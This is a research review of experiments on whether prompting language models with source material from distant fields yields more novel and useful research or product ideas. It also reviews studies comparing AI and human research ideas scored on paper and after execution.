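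Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, ran an experiment comparing people who knew the market for a new product with people from "analogous markets", which are distant but share a similar problem or need. People from analogous markets proposed solutions that were more novel but had less potential for immediate use. This would count against them with a panel that cares mostly about impact and feasibility, as OpenIDEO's seems to have done.

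Chan and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the success of outsiders with the weak results for far sources. Using a distant field is hard for someone who doesn't know it, because they have to learn how it works and may be misled by a shallow resemblance. An expert in the field already knows how it works and can see which comparisons will fail. On this view, a company with a hard problem should look for a collaborator from a distant field, not just an article about it.

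Hargadon and Sutton's earlier study of IDEO itself fits this explanation. The firm's designers were deeply immersed in several disciplines and combined their different kinds of expertise in brainstorming sessions. But the explanation is still mostly conjecture, and Chan's dissertation describes direct tests as "scarce or non-existent". A simple test would give the same far source to people who know its field and people who don't, then compare their ideas.

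Outsiders could also succeed for reasons unrelated to knowledge of a distant field. They may describe the problem differently or be less attached to the solutions that insiders take for granted. If outsiders succeed because of their expertise, language models could use far sources better than most designers can, because their training covers many fields in some depth. But broad knowledge won't be enough if the advantage comes from detachment, since a model trained on the alignment literature has also learned its usual approaches.

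## Language models given source material from distant fields

A language model's broad knowledge may help it use a far source, but the model may also come up with the comparison unprompted, in which case supplying the source adds little. Four experiments from 2026 tested whether far sources improve proposals, using consumer products, biomedical problems, machine learning methods and video games. None of them used alignment problems or tested how to judge proposals.

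### Random sources for everyday products

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven language models to invent new features for ten products, such as a backpack and a car. One prompt paired each product with a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus or a hospital, and asked the person or model to describe a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. The other prompt gave no source and asked for an unmet user need and a feature to meet it. Each person received one of the prompts, and each model received both.

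A language model then rewrote each of the 2,800 ideas in one or two sentences that left out the source, so that style wouldn't give away the author. About ten people rated each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment.

People's ideas scored 2.93 for originality with a source and 2.57 without one. The models' ideas scored higher than people's under both prompts, but random sources did not significantly raise the models' average.

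The average doesn't show the effect of distance. Liu and colleagues measured distance by comparing embeddings of sentences from the Wikipedia articles on the product and the source. More distant pairs led to more original ideas from both people and models. Pairing a sneaker with a sofa led to cushioned soles, while pairing a car with an octopus led to a car with suction pads for parking on steep walls. For the two highest-rated models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the gain over the user-need prompt grew as the researchers dropped the closer pairs.

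| Pairs included | Gain in originality | p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Most distant half | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| Most distant tenth | 0.24 | 0.024 |

These gains are small on a five-point scale and probably a little inflated, because the two models were singled out for their high scores with sources, which favors any model that was lucky under that prompt. The last row is based on ten pairs, or 20 ideas. The gain grows gradually, so there is no reason to think the halfway point is special. The point at which the gain becomes statistically significant depends partly on how many ideas the researchers collected.

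Liu and colleagues suggest that models gain less than people because they already draw on many fields without help. A person meets roughly 1.7 billion words by age 60, while developers trained three of the models on 15 to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But if knowledge alone explained the difference, the strongest models should have gained least from distant sources. They did not, so Liu and colleagues think these models may also be better at using the sources they are given.

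People and models used the sources differently. Given a pickle as a source of ideas for a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, whereas a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. The first author scored all 1,400 ideas that came from sources, from 1 for copying an appearance to 5 for carrying over a mechanism. Most of the models' ideas scored near the top and most of the people's near the bottom. Among people's ideas, each additional point on this scale was associated with a 0.21-point increase in usefulness and a 0.06-point increase in originality. Low effort could explain the people's results, although several models instructed to answer like a lazy person gave shorter ideas that still carried over mechanisms.

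This suggests that models can fairly easily work out which relations carry over, a step that seems to have taken up much of the students' time in the patent experiments. It doesn't show that far sources give models better ideas. Across all the ideas, those rated more original tended to be rated less feasible (a correlation of −0.74), and the raters were members of the public judging a sentence or two. The comparison prompt also directed attention to users' needs, so the experiment compares a random source with another kind of help rather than with no help.

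### How far models range without help

Other evidence casts doubt on whether models draw on a wide range of fields by themselves. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for ten analogies to each of hundreds of sentences and short stories. Even when the prompt asked for creative and diverse analogies, a set of ten formed only about two groups when sorted by field. The most varied model, Grok 4.5, averaged 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

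Using several models adds only limited variety, because many of them tend to draw on the same fields. Changing how a model picks its next word does increase variety, but usually lowers quality somewhat. For one small model, Phi-4-mini, the setting that gave the most variety lowered the average quality score from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5. For another, Mistral 7B, a different setting raised variety considerably and lowered quality only from 4.32 to 4.21. These tests used literary sentences rather than research problems, but variety also fell among Anthropic's AARs.

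Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, had already found near-duplicates among the analogies that GPT-3 wrote for six design problems. They also found that a researcher's guesses about which analogies would be useful did not correlate with how helpful people found them in use, so discarding analogies too early may lose useful ones.

Models also tend to stay close to a paper when they propose a follow-up to it. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-4o propose the next paper after each of 150 computer science papers. The proposals were 0.149 closer in cosine to the original than the papers that later cited it. Most citing papers don't continue the work they cite, and in a fairer comparison with only those that do, the gap was 0.048. Instructing the model twice to write an improved version moved its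 proposals 0.045 farther away. Proposals can therefore be moved somewhat farther from the original without source material from a distant field, although distance alone doesn't make a proposal better.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because a single idea from a model can be unusual for a person while a hundred ideas from the same model still come from a handful of fields. A laboratory that asks for a hundred proposals has more reason to worry about this narrow range than about whether each proposal is unusual.

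### Writing out the analogy first

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to look in other fields. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, compared this request with a method based on Gentner's account of analogy. The method makes two calls to a model:

1. In the extraction call, the model lists the objects in a research problem, what each one does, and the relations between them. It then proposes analogies to other fields. For each analogy it writes down which object corresponds to which and which relations the two fields share. The prompt tells it to match objects by function, not by surface similarity.
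2. In the search call, the model receives the problem and one analogy. It looks in the other field for an existing method that works on the corresponding objects and preserves the shared relations.

One problem concerned an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body. The model matched the implant with a leaking underground tank, the drug with a contaminant, and healthy tissue with protected water. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through an uneven medium, and other processes carry some of it away. The search then found software that hydrologists use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

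Shen, Druckmann and Zou tested the method on 50 biomedical problems with three models. A second prompt asked the model to name other fields and then search each one, but without writing out an analogy. A third just asked for solutions. To measure variety, they used the Vendi Score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n items, divides it by n and takes the eigenvalues λ of the result:

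Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the items are the same and n, the number of items, if they have nothing in common. Two texts with a cosine of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of about 1.75. The first two rows of the table cover 150 solutions per problem from the three models combined. The other rows show the share of solutions that counted as novel.

| | Solutions only | Other fields requested | Analogy written out |
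|---|---|---|---|
| Different fields (Vendi Score) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Different solutions (Vendi Score) | 5.8 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Novel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Novel, GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Novel, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Just asking the models to use other fields hardly increased the number of fields they drew on, because they kept naming the same few. But it made more of the solutions novel, which suggests that even these few fields contain methods nobody has tried on the problem. Writing out the analogy roughly doubled the variety of both fields and solutions.

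The novelty figures need some caution. A language model searched related papers to decide whether anyone had applied the solution to the problem before, a test that a senseless combination would easily pass. Shen, Druckmann and Zou therefore showed four biomedical AI researchers 50 pairs of solutions, each containing one from a written-out analogy and one from the prompt that asked for other fields. Two researchers judged each pair. They chose the analogy solution as more novel 78% of the time. They considered 67% of the analogy solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others, but agreed on which analogy solutions were reasonable only slightly more often than expected by chance.

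### Is the extra variety worth the cost?

The selection formula from the patent experiments gives a rough answer. Suppose that idea quality follows a normal distribution and that the Vendi Score is the number of independent ideas, about 8 when the prompt asks for other fields and 16 when the model writes out analogies. The best of 8 ideas is then expected to be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 to be 1.77 above. Suppose also that an idea is reasonable if its quality is above some fixed bar. The mean of all ideas is 1.08 standard deviations above the bar if 86% of them clear it, but only 0.44 above if 67% do.

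With equal spreads and a grader accuracy of 0.5, the chosen ideas have these expected heights above the bar:

- Other fields requested: 1.08 + 0.5 × 1.42 = 1.79
- Analogy written out: 0.44 + 0.5 × 1.77 = 1.32

The lower average quality therefore outweighs the benefit of the extra variety. Analogies would do better only if the quality of their solutions varied at least 35% more, or 13% more with a perfect grader. This calculation isn't conclusive, because nobody measured that variation and a yes-or-no verdict on which the judges disagreed is a poor measure of quality. It does show that having twice as many different ideas can help less than it sounds.

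The laboratory can use both kinds of prompt, though. Shen, Druckmann and Zou recommend adding analogy solutions to the ordinary ones. The best ordinary proposal then stays available, and the main danger is that a poor grader will pass it over for a more exotic one.

### Four solutions carried out

Shen, Druckmann and Zou also picked one promising solution for each of four further biomedical problems and had a coding agent carry it out.

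| Problem | Analogy | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers respond differently to the same economic policy | Finite mixture models | Error in the predicted range of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when combined with an existing model |
| Which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picks a signal out of noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat all 14 existing methods on one of two accuracy measures |
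| How one side of the brain influences the other | One network affects another amid heavy local traffic | A causal discovery method called PCMCI | Predicted mice's decisions about as well as the published method (correlations of 0.34 and 0.32) |
| How well short strands of DNA or RNA work as drugs | A chess piece's value depends on its square | Tables of values by position | Beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons |

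These tests are valuable because they measure results instead of impressions. They show that a model can use ideas from a distant field to produce a working method, at least on problems where solutions can be graded by their outcomes. In the first case, the borrowed method alone predicted the average response poorly, scoring 0.08 compared with the existing model's 0.47. Combining the two kept most of the existing model's accuracy (0.45) and captured the differences between cells much better. Near knowledge was evidently useful for proposing ideas as well.

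But the tests don't show that the analogies were necessary, because nobody implemented solutions from the other two prompts. Finite mixture models are a standard statistical tool, and a model could well have suggested them without a comparison to consumers. The four solutions also came from a slightly different system. Shen, Druckmann and Zou replaced the search model with Perplexity Deep Research, an AI search tool, because the other models had invented sources and code repositories. We can also learn little about how often the method fails from one chosen success per problem.

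### Relevant sources against random ones

If far sources help because they share relations with the problem, sources chosen for their relevance should do better than sources drawn at random. Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, tested this with a system called PaperGym. Their experiment is the closest of the four to alignment research because its 30 problems are about machine learning. They point to the same kind of transfer in AI safety, where a technique for fooling image classifiers became an automated way of writing jailbreaks.

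PaperGym has a library of 1,167 short descriptions of problems and methods, taken from 446 papers in seven fields. GPT-5 proposed a method for each problem under four conditions: with no sources, with 21 from the problem's own field, with up to 21 from across the seven fields, or with 21 drawn at random from the library. To find the cross-field sources, the system restated the problem in the vocabulary of each field and looked up the three closest matches to each version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the more novel proposal from each pair it compared.

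| Cross-field sources compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Same-field sources | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Random sources | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0.86 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Choi and Song conclude that models benefit from varied material but don't yet make good use of the reason for choosing a particular source. The evidence is too weak to support the claim that models benefit from varied material. With 30 problems and no ties, one side needs at least 21 wins for a significant result. If the true win rate for cross-field sources were 60%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference less than a fifth of the time.

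The tie with random sources is just as uncertain. Fourteen wins out of 30 is compatible with a true win rate from about 28% to 66%. The cross-field sources were also not very relevant, averaging 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that a source only shares a general area with the problem. The comparison with random sources may therefore reflect the quality of the search more than the value of relevant far sources. The cross-field sources did better on one measure, as the model named a source it hadn't really used in 1 of 30 proposals with them and in 8 of 30 with random sources (p = 0.016).

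Any gain in novelty came with drawbacks. Average novelty scores rose from 3.97 with no sources to 4.13 with either cross-field or random ones, while average coherence fell from 3.63 to 3.33. When the judge compared how well proposals addressed the problem, it favored the one without sources 15 times and the cross-field one 6 times, with nine ties (p = 0.08). One problem was how to extend a training technique from language to graphs and sensor data. The judge found the cross-field proposal, which borrowed from robotics and speech research, more novel than the one without sources, but less coherent and less directly tied to the problem.

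The "cross-field" distance here is also modest. Robotics and speech recognition are both branches of machine learning and share methods and much of their vocabulary. Results might differ in either direction if the sources came from auditing or immunology.

### Looking for a best distance

Judges' opinions of novelty are a weak guide to whether an idea is good, so Aguilar Martín tried to avoid them by comparing ideas for video games with games that came out later. The study drew 1,800 pieces of source material from nine collections, including older games, recipes, patents and random Wikipedia articles, and spread each collection's pieces evenly over five levels of distance. GPT-4o proposed two games for each piece. One prompt described the material as something the model had happened to read, and the other also told it to use the material as inspiration. Aguilar Martín registered the predictions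 and the analysis in advance, in a project log with locally set dates.

The outcome measure was

margin = highest cosine with a later game − highest cosine with an earlier game

A positive margin means an idea is closer to what came next than to what already existed. If a middle distance were best, as Fu and colleagues proposed for designers, the margin would rise and then fall as sources got farther away. It did not do so with either of the two embedding models tested.

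This result is of little use as evidence against a best distance, because the margin mostly reflected the difference in format between store listings and proposals. As a check, Aguilar Martín scored real games from the later period, which ought to do very well. They beat ideas written without any source material by 0.021. When GPT-4o rewrote the same games in the format of its own ideas, the advantage fell to 0.009 with one embedding model and to 0.002 with the other, and the second figure can't be distinguished from zero.

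The null result is therefore uninformative. The data can't rule out a middle-distance peak as large as the entire advantage of a rewritten real game.

Some findings don't depend on the margin. Farther material led to ideas that were less like any existing game. When the model was instructed to use the material, the ideas also became less coherent with distance, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The same trade-off between coherence and novelty appeared in PaperGym. When GPT-4o was instructed to build on an older game, its ideas had a slightly lower margin than those it wrote with no material. That fits the worry that near sources keep a model's ideas close to what already exists, but an idea built on an old game will resemble old games almost by definition, which lowers its margin.

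### Distance, variety or mapping

Far sources could help because they are distant, because a collection of them is varied, or because using one makes the model write out how it maps onto the problem. Knowing which of these matters could save a developer a good deal of effort, because a random draw is enough to supply variety, while choosing by distance requires a reliable measure of distance and explicit mapping requires extra calls to the model.

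The best evidence that distant sources lead to more original ideas comes from Liu and colleagues. Each idea had one source and every model received the same instructions, so neither the mix of sources in a prompt nor the request for a mapping can explain why distant pairs did better. The effect may still be due to something other than distance, such as vividness, since a distant source like an octopus is also more vivid than a sofa. More original ideas also tended to be less feasible.

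Variety could explain PaperGym's results, because random sources from several fields did about as well as chosen ones. But moving from one field to seven changed the sources' distance as well as their variety. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give one group of prompts 21 sources from a single distant field and another group 21 sources from several equally distant fields. If variety matters, the second group should produce better proposals.

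The evidence for explicit mapping is the hardest to interpret because, in the experiment by Shen, Druckmann and Zou, the written-out analogies also came from more fields, and more distant ones, than the solutions from the other prompts. A language model rated the matches between objects as about equally meaningful for all three prompts, though this is weak evidence, since people agreed with that model's preferences only 60% of the time. Still, the extraction call may help mainly by leading the model to unusual fields. Listing a problem's objects and relations first gives the model something specific to match, while a model asked for useful fields can default to the ones it usually suggests.

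An experimenter could easily check this by keeping the fields that the extraction call proposed, deleting the mappings, and running the search with only the field names. If the solutions were just as varied and reasonable, a list of unusual fields would be enough, but if they got worse, the mappings would be contributing something.

Shen, Druckmann and Zou put the cost of their method at about two cents per problem. At that price, a laboratory could generate proposals using near, far, random and mapped sources and spend nearly all of its budget carrying them out to see which ones work.

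## AI research ideas scored on paper and then carried out

A laboratory could save most of the cost of carrying out proposals if a grader could pick the good ones in advance. To test how well experts do this, researchers at Stanford University had them score research ideas on paper, had other people carry out the ideas, and then had the results scored. These studies are mainly relevant to the judging half of the two-part rule.

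### A blind comparison in 2024

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from 49 language-processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as bias, factuality and safety. Each researcher chose a topic and the system supplied an idea on the same one, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics. Both sides used the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones after this rewriting were right half the time, no better than guessing.

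Each researcher wrote one idea, spending 5.5 hours on it on average. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and they typically ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) therefore describes the study as a comparison of two particular ways of generating and selecting ideas. The system worked from near sources, since each prompt included ten papers relevant to the topic.

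Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. Each idea got two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The first author also chose a second set of 49 AI ideas by hand, 17 of which the system had also chosen.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
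| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but differences that small could easily be chance. The hand-picked AI ideas had the highest overall score, though their lead over the human ideas was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

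Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and novel (0.73) they found an idea, and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). They also disagreed a good deal. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would put in the top or bottom quarter, the predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gave 66% and 72% for reviews of full papers at two machine learning conferences.

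### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. Each participant chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without being told where it came from. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method. On average they spent 94 hours on an AI idea and 113 on a human one. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

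| Score | AI, before | AI, after | Change | Human, before | Human, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' earlier lead. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on each measure, but these final differences were not significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

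Careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. The people who carried them out knew their topics slightly better than the people who carried out the human ideas, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. The passage of time can't explain the loss of novelty either, because the human ideas had aged just as much.

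Some of the drop may be due to luck in the first round of scoring. In the full 2024 study, AI ideas led human ideas on expected effectiveness by 0.38 or 0.47 points, depending on who chose the AI ideas. Among the ideas that people went on to carry out, the lead was 1.17. If the extra 0.7 points or so came from generous reviewers, it would probably have disappeared when a new panel scored the ideas, even without any experiments. That would account for about two-fifths of the 1.83-point difference between the AI and human drops in effectiveness. It would explain almost none of the difference in novelty, where the AI lead was similar in the full study and among the ideas carried out. The study had no control group of ideas that new reviewers scored again without seeing results, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to luck.

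### What reviewers could see on paper

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea called "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" would be worth accepting at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the measured results. A reviewer of "Empathetic Cascading Networks" gave it a low score because it did little better than prompting the model to be empathetic.

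Reviewers who saw the completed experiments also criticized their design, citing missing baselines, unusual metrics, heavy computing requirements and methods that wouldn't generalize. Some of these faults had been present in the written proposals, and one AI idea relied on a dataset that turned out not to exist. Reviewers judging ideas on paper in the 2024 study had noticed unsuitable datasets and missing baselines in other AI ideas, but they mentioned such faults much less often, and the faults evidently didn't stop AI ideas from scoring well.

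Six of the AI ideas called for people to judge the output, but the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer was excited by a proposal's plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, and a later reviewer criticized the finished project for having no human evaluation. The plan had made the proposal look better than any project likely to come from it. However, leaving out these six ideas didn't change the study's conclusions.

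It makes sense that novelty was easier to judge in advance than effectiveness. A reviewer who doubts that an idea is new can look for earlier papers, and 80 of the 298 reviews in 2024 linked to some. Reviewers had no comparable record of results for judging whether an idea would work. Even so, novelty scores from before and after execution barely correlated, at −0.02 across the AI ideas and −0.08 across the human ideas.

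The other correlations were weak too.

| Correlation between scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These figures are rough estimates of grader accuracy, ρ, for experts who read a proposal for half an hour. They probably understate it, because the later scores contain errors of their own. If those errors are independent of the earlier ones, then

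ρ = r / c

where r is the correlation in the table and c is the correlation between the later scores and true quality. With c = 0.7, an r of 0.17 would mean a ρ of about 0.25. The AI ideas were also the top few from a large pool, and it is harder to rank ideas that have all passed the same selection.

In the invented example used earlier to explain selection, far sources were the better choice among 100 ideas only if accuracy (ρ) was above about 0.40, so an accuracy of 0.25 would favor near sources. But with only 24 AI ideas, the study's correlation of 0.17 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54, so it can't show which sources are better. The study also didn't give reviewers the results of similar past ideas, so it doesn't show whether near cases would have made them more accurate.

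### Experiments with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The finding that the reviewers' predictions were weak is less likely to be out of date, because it concerns people. Nobody seems to have repeated the randomized comparison with a 2026 model, but there have been other tests.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, automated the experiments. A language model proposed changes to a training program, a model wrote the code, and a cluster of GPUs ran it and returned a score. The two problems, both outcome-gradable, were to improve a small model's accuracy at mathematics and to train a small language model faster. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it, so a failed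 run doesn't necessarily mean a bad idea.

The models then searched for better ideas over ten rounds. In each new round, they based some proposals on earlier ones that had beaten the baseline and tried to make the rest different from anything proposed earlier.

| | Starting program | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

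The AI system roughly matched the best result from a Stanford graduate class on mathematics, but on training time it was far behind the specialists in a public contest.

The average quality of ideas matters less when a laboratory can test them all and keep the best. On the training-time problem, the goal was to reach the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error, in a fixed time. GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.89, much worse than the starting program's 3.26, while its ideas for adjusting existing settings averaged 3.25. But the best new algorithm reached 3.17, and the best adjustment reached only 3.20. GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many new algorithms as adjustments, which gave new algorithms more chances to produce the best result. New algorithms aren't necessarily far analogies, but if far analogies also had a worse average and a better best result,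 they would be worth trying on problems where ideas can be graded by their outcomes.

The search is also evidence that near cases can help with proposing ideas. GPT-5 did better when it could see the results of its earlier ideas than when it produced the same number of ideas without seeing those results. This counts against the claim that proposing and judging need different material, although Si and colleagues didn't test whether far sources would have helped as much.

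Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose research ideas by rewarding it when its ideas produced good results. The average score rose, but the best score did not. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end, as the model learned to propose ideas that reliably ran. A laboratory that trains its idea-generating model this way could lose the variety that makes selecting among ideas worthwhile.

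Open-ended questions have been harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test that gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Recurring problems included poor judgment about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to design flaws, and difficulty abandoning approaches that weren't working. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have just answered a question themselves may be hard to satisfy. Still, most of these problems concern judgment rather than the ability to run experiments.

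In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers compared proposals from six recent models with research papers from 2026, without carrying out the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation, 12 lower for feasibility and 20 lower for expected success. In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers had expected AI ideas to be at least as effective as human ones.

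The models hadn't necessarily got worse. The human ideas in 2024 were mostly a few hours old, whereas those in *IdeaTaste* came from finished papers, so researchers had already had the chance to drop whatever didn't work. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which could have affected their scores.

In Zhong and colleagues' study, proposals that overlapped with a 2026 paper scored 15 points below the human papers for expected success, and those that didn't scored 26 points below. They conclude that the proposals without a human counterpart were weaker, not overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but reviewers may also find it harder to believe in an idea that resembles nothing they know. Researchers would have to carry out both kinds of proposal to distinguish these explanations, because the earlier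 execution study gives little reason to trust scores given on paper.

### Models tend to combine, people more often replace

Scores for single ideas don't show whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined this question in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, using 11,683 papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these works and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they used. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

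Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, started from the observation that some lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% of the AI ideas proposed merging or unifying existing approaches, compared with 5% of the human ideas.

To compare the whole range of ideas, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

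P(c) is the share of human ideas in category c, and Q(c) is the share of a model's ideas in that category. The result is the proportion of the model's ideas that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. For the gaps that ideas addressed, this proportion ranged from 0.35 to 0.52. The models' excess of "disconnected" gaps ranged from 35 to 52 percentage points, so this excess accounts for nearly all of the difference.

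In a closer look at two of the models, the typical operation in AI ideas was to "integrate" (34%, compared with 2% of human ideas). People more often proposed to "replace" something (9%, compared with 1% of AI ideas). *IdeaTaste* illustrates the difference with an example. Some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time, so the computer has to keep fetching new ones. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the model to reuse the experts it had just used. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need and fetch them early. Another AI proposal matched the paper's approach, so models can come up with such changes.

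Turning on reasoning mode didn't help. When Chen and colleagues tried it, the share of "disconnected" gaps rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers also moved both models slightly farther from the human distribution.

The task probably encouraged this habit, because it gave the model several papers and asked it to find gaps across them. The human authors did not start from such a list, which Chen and colleagues worked out later from the finished papers. They report that rewording the prompt made little difference, but every version of the task started from a set of papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts.

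Even so, the result suggests a risk in using far sources. Combining closely related papers isn't a far analogy, but a model prompted with a distant field also has to connect two things. It could produce more proposals to integrate one method with another, with one of them taken from a more distant field. The prompt might avoid this by having the model identify which part of the existing method the far source gives a reason to remove or replace.

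### Novelty and feasibility

Far sources made ideas more original but often less feasible or coherent in the experiments described earlier. Some systems that push a model towards novelty without a far source show a similar trade-off. *More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes one such system, InciteResearch, which turns a researcher's vague dissatisfaction into a proposal. It lists the hidden assumptions behind a line of research and rates each on how feasible it would be to work around and how novel the result would be. It then drops the assumption with the highest product of the two ratings and builds a proposal without it.

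Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, but nobody carried any of them out. Two professors checked 26 proposals in one field and agreed moderately well with the models.

| | InciteResearch | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.25 | 3.67 |
| Feasibility | 3.09 | 3.44 |
| Impact | 4.40 | 3.81 |

The gain in novelty is hard to interpret because the graders were instructed to look for broken assumptions, which InciteResearch is designed to produce. Feasibility meant only whether the method was technically possible, so a proposal could score well and still be too expensive or slow for a laboratory to carry out.

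Novelty and feasibility don't always trade off against each other. When Yu and Qiu removed the step that breaks assumptions, both fell, novelty to 3.50 and feasibility to 2.72. They also compared initial inspirations from the research field with unrelated ones, such as a description of luggage that fitted into a space only after somebody rearranged it. InciteResearch scored higher with unrelated inspirations than with related ones on both novelty (4.33 versus 4.17) and feasibility (3.17 versus 3.01). With the plain prompt, unrelated inspirations lowered novelty and raised feasibility.

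Expert reviews also show little sign of a general conflict between novelty and feasibility. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the correlation between the two was only −0.07, far weaker than among the ideas for everyday products described earlier. All the prompting ideas had to be feasible within a few months, which may have hidden a trade-off that would appear among more ambitious projects.

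Ideas with weak content can still score high on novelty. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also had ideas scored on paper, in this case by automated judges. The judges rated GPT-5.5's ideas as highly novel but much lower in quality than those from the researchers' own system. The researchers called such ideas "novel-but-empty".

### An experiment nobody has run

None of the execution studies varied analogical distance, so they can't show whether ideas from far sources drop more or less in score than other ideas when carried out. The 2024 system used papers on its own topic, and the automated search of 2026 used its own earlier results.

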